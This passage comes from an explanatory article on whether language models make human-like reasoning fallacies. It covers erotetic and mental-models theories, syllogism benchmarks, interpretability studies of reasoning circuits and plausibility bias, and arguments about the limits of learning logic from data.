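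*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gave an early reason to expect the share to rise. It relied on the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people treat information as raising questions and try to answer them as directly as possible. Suppose a hand of cards contains either an ace and a queen or a king and a jack, and you learn that it contains an ace. Most people conclude that there is a queen, because they treat the first premise as a question about which pair is in the hand and the ace as the answer. The conclusion doesn't follow, since the hand could contain a king, a jack and an ace but no queen.

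According to the theory, the same habit also produces many correct inferences. A model could therefore learn the habit from text in which most of the reasoning is sound, and pick up human fallacies with it.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems about logic, probability and decisions. When asked what followed, GPT-3 answered correctly 56% of the time, GPT-3.5 48% and GPT-4 64%. The share of answers that were fallacies predicted by a theory of human reasoning rose from 18% to 33% and then 34%. GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3, but nearly all of its errors were the predicted fallacies. The rise was much less clear when the researchers supplied the predicted conclusion and asked whether it followed, with the models endorsing fallacies 18%, 23% and 20% of the time.

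A larger study, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026), tested the same idea on 38 models. It used a program based on the erotetic theory to generate 383 problems, each of which should lead people to a fallacy. Most involve combinations of "and", "or" and "not" rather than syllogisms, with subjects such as imaginary planets and alchemical substances. In one problem, the first premise is that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible to the naked eye. The second is that moon 2 is either visible or not visible, which adds no information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, as the theory predicts.

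For each model, Richardson and colleagues calculated a fallacy rate:

fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all logically incorrect answers

The researchers compared each model's fallacy rate with its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better response. Higher-scoring models tended to have higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The correlation was 0.49 when the researchers instead used estimates of training compute, which were available for 19 models. Accuracy on the problems averaged 40.6% and did not correlate with the Arena score.

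This does not contradict the results for PaLM 2 or those of Poddar and colleagues, in which better models made fewer errors of most kinds. The fallacy rate leaves out correct answers, so it can rise whether a model's accuracy goes up, down or stays the same. The data of Poddar and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Llama 3.1 8B got 36% of the answers wrong, and about 58% of those errors were on problems where belief and logic conflicted. DeepSeek V3.1 got only 4% wrong, but about 96% of its errors were on such problems. These shares are at most an illustration, because they are also affected by the classification of nonsense words as unbelievable.

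Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which makes people less likely to commit some of these fallacies. The theory predicts this, because it is harder to treat a statement as the answer to a question that has not come up yet. The reversal significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. In GPT-4.5, for example, it turned 68% of the fallacies into correct answers. This effect differs from the one in PaLM 2, which concerns the order of terms within the premises.

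The correlation of 0.36 is moderate, with capability accounting for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by fallacy rate. The researchers do not claim that capability causes the change. They chose the problems because the theory predicted a fallacy on each one, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how well the models reason in general. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the premises, even if it only repeated one of them. A weak model could score well by repeating premises, which may partly explain why accuracy did not rise with capability.

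The test also gave models little chance to reason at length. The example prompts included an instruction to answer immediately, and models designed for extended reasoning could use at most 2,400 tokens for it. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. The researchers did not give these 383 problems to people, so they counted an error as human-like if the theory predicted it.

A more recent study avoids that last problem by comparing models directly with human answers. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. It compared errors on 56 puzzles that people and every model setting had got wrong at least once. On this task too, stronger models' errors were harder to tell from people's than weaker models' errors were, as measured by a statistical classifier.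 The strongest models now solve almost all of these puzzles.

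## Do larger models reason more deliberately?

A language model can make the same mistakes as people for different reasons, so matching answers do not show how it reasons. To investigate this, Eisape and colleagues compared the PaLM 2 models' answers with those of mReasoner, a program based on the Mental Models theory that simulates how people solve syllogisms. They concluded that larger models reason more deliberately.

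### How mReasoner solves a syllogism

According to the Mental Models theory, which Philip Johnson-Laird set out in a 1983 book, people imagine individuals, draw a conclusion from them and sometimes check it by looking for a counterexample. mReasoner follows the same steps, and four adjustable parameters control the process.

| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| LEN | The average number of individuals |
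| BROAD | The tendency to consider every kind of individual the premises allow, and not just the kinds people usually think of |
| SYSTM2 | The chance of searching for a counterexample to the first conclusion |
| WEAKEN | The tendency to replace a refuted conclusion with a weaker one instead of answering "nothing follows" |

SYSTM2 is named after "System 2", a common psychology term for slow, deliberate thinking. BROAD matters because people tend to overlook some possibilities. For "some artists are bakers", the usual set contains an artist who is a baker and an artist who may or may not be one. It leaves out bakers who are not artists, although the premise allows them.

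Suppose the premises are "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists". mReasoner might begin with three individuals: an artist who is also a baker and a chemist, an artist who is also a baker, and an artist. Anything else about them remains open. The first individual makes "some artists are chemists" true, so the program wrongly gives that answer if it doesn't check it.

If the program does check, it can add an individual, move a property between individuals, or break one individual into two. Here it could break the first individual into an artist who is a baker and a baker who is a chemist. Both premises are still true, but no artist has to be a chemist. The program has found a counterexample and can correctly answer "nothing follows".

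In other cases it is better to weaken the conclusion. People are tempted to conclude that all artists are chemists when given the premises of AA4, "all bakers are artists" and "all bakers are chemists". Adding an artist who is neither a baker nor a chemist refutes that conclusion. Changing "all" to "some" gives the valid conclusion "some artists are chemists".

### From 216 numbers to one score

Eisape and colleagues chose six values for each parameter, which gave 6⁴ = 1,296 versions of mReasoner. The program makes some choices at random, so they ran each version 100 times on each syllogism. They dropped versions that took longer than 60 seconds, which left 923. They described each version by the same 216 proportions (27 syllogisms times eight conclusions) that they had used to compare people with language models.

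Many of these numbers rise and fall together. For example, a version that seldom looks for counterexamples will tend to make hasty errors on several syllogisms at once. Principal component analysis takes advantage of this. It finds the weighted sum of the 216 numbers on which the 923 versions differ most, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. Any reasoner's score on a component is

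score = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

where *xᵢ* is one of the reasoner's 216 proportions, *mᵢ* is the average of that proportion over the 923 versions, and *wᵢ* is its weight.

The first component accounted for 77% of the variance among the versions. It rose mainly with SYSTM2 and to a lesser degree with WEAKEN, so the researchers interpreted it as a measure of deliberate reasoning. Larger PaLM 2 models scored higher on it. The second component mostly tracked BROAD and accounted for much less of the variance.

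But that component also rose strongly with accuracy, so the larger models might have scored higher because they were right more often. To check, the researchers set the proportion of correct answers to zero for every reasoner and rescaled the remaining proportions to total 100%. If a model gave the right answer 60% of the time and two wrong answers 30% and 10%, the wrong answers would become 75% and 25%. They then repeated the analysis on these errors alone.

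The new first component had a correlation of 0.6 with SYSTM2, less than 0.15 with each of the other parameters, and zero with accuracy. Larger PaLM 2 models still scored higher on it, so even their mistakes looked more like those of a reasoner who searches for counterexamples.

Larger Llama 2 models also scored higher at first, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the correct answers. With only three Llama 2 models, a real trend would be hard to detect. But the PaLM 2 trend rests on only four models, and removing correct answers magnifies rare ones. If a model solves a syllogism 98% of the time, its error profile for that syllogism is based entirely on the other 2% of its answers.

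### Does the score measure deliberation?

The researchers say their conclusion assumes that language models use the same strategies as people, which they consider reasonable because the models learn from human text. But the method can't test this assumption, because it gives a score to any list of 216 proportions, even one from a reasoner that never imagines any individuals. The 77% figure describes how versions of mReasoner differ from each other, not how well mReasoner fits PaLM 2, so it doesn't support the assumption either.

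Eisape and colleagues also mention Lance Rips's theory that people apply rules of logic, and Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford's theory that people estimate probabilities with limited mental resources. A third theory, by MH Tessler (a coauthor of the syllogism study), Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, combines probability, rules of thumb and assumptions about what a speaker means. Eisape and colleagues left comparing these theories to future work and acknowledged that language models might not fit any of them.

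Different theories can also predict the same answers. Richardson and colleagues note that the erotetic theory, in which people reason by raising and answering questions, has reproduced predictions of the Mental Models theory on deductive tasks. So even for people, a theory that predicts the answers may be wrong about the reasoning behind them.

The analysis also left out the 37 syllogisms with no valid conclusion. These are the best test of whether a model searches for counterexamples, because the search should lead it to answer "nothing follows". The example about artists, bakers and chemists is one of them, and its counterexample needs only two people. Yet the PaLM 2 models almost never answered "nothing follows" when they wrote out their reasoning, which counts against the idea that they search for counterexamples as a careful person would.

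WEAKEN has no effect in this example because the first conclusion is already a "some" statement, so it can't be weakened from "all" to "some". This matters because a high WEAKEN value also makes "nothing follows" rare, and larger models did resemble versions with high WEAKEN. The text that the models wrote before answering might have provided further evidence, but the analysis used only the final answers, and the limit on the text's length left little room for a search anyway.

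The safest conclusion is that larger PaLM 2 models give answers that look more like those of a deliberate human reasoner. They may or may not reach those answers by deliberating.

### Why might models reason better than people?

Eisape and colleagues suggest that source code may be part of the reason the larger models were more accurate than people. PaLM 2's training data included code, and training on code may help a model reason more effectively. They propose a controlled experiment to test this hypothesis.

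Two of the study's leaders later ran an experiment of this kind, though not on PaLM 2. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained small models (about 374 million parameters) on different mixtures of English web text and code. One series kept the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0% to 90%. The other kept the amount of English the same and added code, up to half of the total. They trained five models on each mixture, starting from different random values.

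More code in the training data improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with formally structured output, such as translating sentences into logical notation. It could also harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. This gives the hypothesis some indirect support, but a syllogism in plain English requires both formal reasoning and an understanding of ordinary language, so the net effect is hard to predict. The earlier studies that Petty and colleagues review also had mixed results. One found that code helped with logical reasoning, but the model trained on code had also seen more data. Another found no benefit on a set of tasks inspired by cognitive psychology.

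Whether a model should avoid human errors depends on its purpose. Eisape and colleagues expect accuracy to matter more than human-likeness in most applications, except in cognitive modelling, which uses programs that reason like people to study human thought. On EA1, for example, a model that checks arguments should give the valid conclusion, while a model of human reasoning should usually give the popular wrong answer.

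### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) did this in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* with GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 345 million parameters. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters for the terms. An answer counted as correct if the model assigned C a higher probability than B as the next word.

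To find which parts of the model were responsible, they first recorded its activity on a normal prompt. They then replaced the second B with a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected, and ran the model again. Finally, they restored the original activity in one part at a time. If this pushed the prediction back toward C, that part contributed to the correct answer.

Most of the parts the researchers found were attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Some heads favour repeating the first premise, "all A are B", which would lead to the wrong answer. Others detect that B appears twice, and a further head uses this information to suppress B. Later heads then carry C to the end of the sentence. Performance fell when the researchers disabled this circuit, but recovered fully when they disabled all the other heads instead.

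Kim and colleagues describe this process as a kind of error correction. It involves no imagined individuals and no search for counterexamples, and they note that it also differs from how human experts apply abstract rules. So a model can get an easy syllogism right without deliberating. But GPT-2 Medium is small and had to answer immediately, so PaLM 2 may work differently, especially when it writes out its reasoning.

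The circuit also had limits. The researchers tested the 15 forms that are valid with or without existential import, and accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. Only four forms reached 60%, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. Accuracy was lowest for arguments like "all chemists are bakers, no artists are bakers, therefore no artists are chemists", where a model that repeats the second premise will end the conclusion with the wrong word.

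When the researchers used real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was no longer sufficient if the premises were false, such as "all people are blond". Other heads, which seem to carry knowledge about the world, also affected the result. Several other small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, had similar circuits.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked more closely at this influence of beliefs. They studied ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 forms. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world and half had conclusions that are false. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it judged an argument valid or invalid. They then subtracted the average activity for "invalid" from the average for "valid":

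v(validity) = mean(valid) − mean(invalid)

The result is a direction in the space of activity patterns. The researchers calculated a second direction, for plausibility, in the same way from the models' judgments of whether statements were true or false. The similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if unrelated. For the two models they describe in most detail, the similarity between validity and plausibility was between 0.48 and 0.64. Validity was much less similar to two other concepts they used for comparison, with values between −0.17 and 0.13.

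This overlap affects the models' answers. The researchers could often reverse a model's judgment of whether an argument was valid by adding the plausibility direction to the model's activity or subtracting it. The content effect also tended to be stronger for models and prompts where the two directions were more similar.

The researchers measured the effect of plausibility as the average gain in accuracy when plausibility favors the right answer. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B gained 39 points on valid arguments and 31 on invalid ones, an average of about 35. The effect was much smaller when models reasoned step by step.

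| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Immediate answer | 81.6% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Step by step | 94.6% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B | Immediate answer | 86.5% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B | Step by step | 96.7% | 0.014 |

This is more direct evidence of useful deliberation than a high score on the mReasoner component, because the researchers compared the same model with and without written reasoning and found that its answers were better with it. Written reasoning also made the models less biased, even though their internal directions for validity and plausibility still overlapped about as much as they did without it. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not yet know why.

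The researchers also reduced the bias without having the models write out their reasoning. They subtracted a model's average activity when judging plausibility from its average activity when judging validity, and added 1.5 times the difference to one layer of the model. The content effect fell to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, with no loss of accuracy. They suspect the overlap comes from the training data, in which most valid arguments probably have true premises.

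### Can training on data produce logical reasoning?

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, argue that more data and training will never be enough for symbolic-level reasoning, which they define as the ability to recognise every valid syllogism and construct a counterexample to every invalid one. When mReasoner checks a conclusion, it attempts something close to the second requirement.

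They tested GPT-5 on 256 syllogistic forms, made by combining each of the 64 pairs of premises with four possible conclusions. The model had to decide whether the premises and conclusion could all be true together, and explain its decision. This also tests validity, since a conclusion is valid exactly when the premises and its negation cannot all be true together.

| Terms | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with a faulty explanation |
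|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 255 (99.6%) | 16 |
| Double words, such as "City_Socrates" | 255 (99.6%) | 21 |
| Single letters | 251 (98.0%) | 15 |
| Long random strings | 256 (100%) | 25 |

GPT-5 made only seven wrong decisions, and it gave a correct explanation each time. It could also give a wrong explanation for a correct decision. These mismatches are a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer, but they don't show that GPT-5 reached its correct answers by an unsound method.

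Dong and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why training on data must fall short. The first is that language models divide probability between possible next words. "All A are B" and "all B are C" together imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C", but a model filling in the blank in "__ A are C" cannot give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. However, the probability of a word is not the model's confidence that a conclusion is valid. One can ask the model about each conclusion separately, as the researchers did with GPT-5, or let it list both.

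The second reason is that training creates conflicting goals. A system should fill in missing parts when it recognises objects but must add nothing to the premises when it draws logical conclusions. The main evidence comes from Euler Net, a network that solves syllogisms from pictures of circles. It scored 99.8% on its original test but only 56% on randomly generated circles. Twenty rounds of further training on its own errors raised the lower score to a peak of 97.8%. When the researchers taught it to reject pictures with missing circles, it still made errors on half-circles, sometimes by completing them.

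These experiments illustrate why a perfect test score does not guarantee correct answers to every possible input, but they don't establish a limit for all systems that learn from data. The researchers cite the influence of word meanings as a similar conflict in language models, but that influence varies greatly between models and can be very small. They also argue that a system cannot improve after reaching 100% accuracy because training stops there. Developers could avoid this by training on explanations or counterexamples as well as final answers.

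Recent mathematics is even harder to reconcile with their conclusion. In December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, rules that transform the points of a space. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, where distances and angles behave much as in ordinary geometry. Specifically, they asked whether every bounded linear operator on such a space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

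The answer is no. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the model constructed an operator with no such subspace, as the limit of a sequence of simpler operators. It built partly on an OpenAI result from October about a related, easier problem. The five-page proof assumes that a suitable subspace exists and derives a contradiction. Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt that version in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Three checkers accepted it, and the audit confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

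One proof does not show that the model would judge every syllogism correctly, which is what Dong and colleagues require. They could also point out that the guarantee that the proof is valid comes from Lean, a symbolic program. But Lean only verified the argument. The model, which was trained on data, produced a valid chain of reasoning far longer than any syllogism and found a counterexample that had eluded mathematicians for decades.
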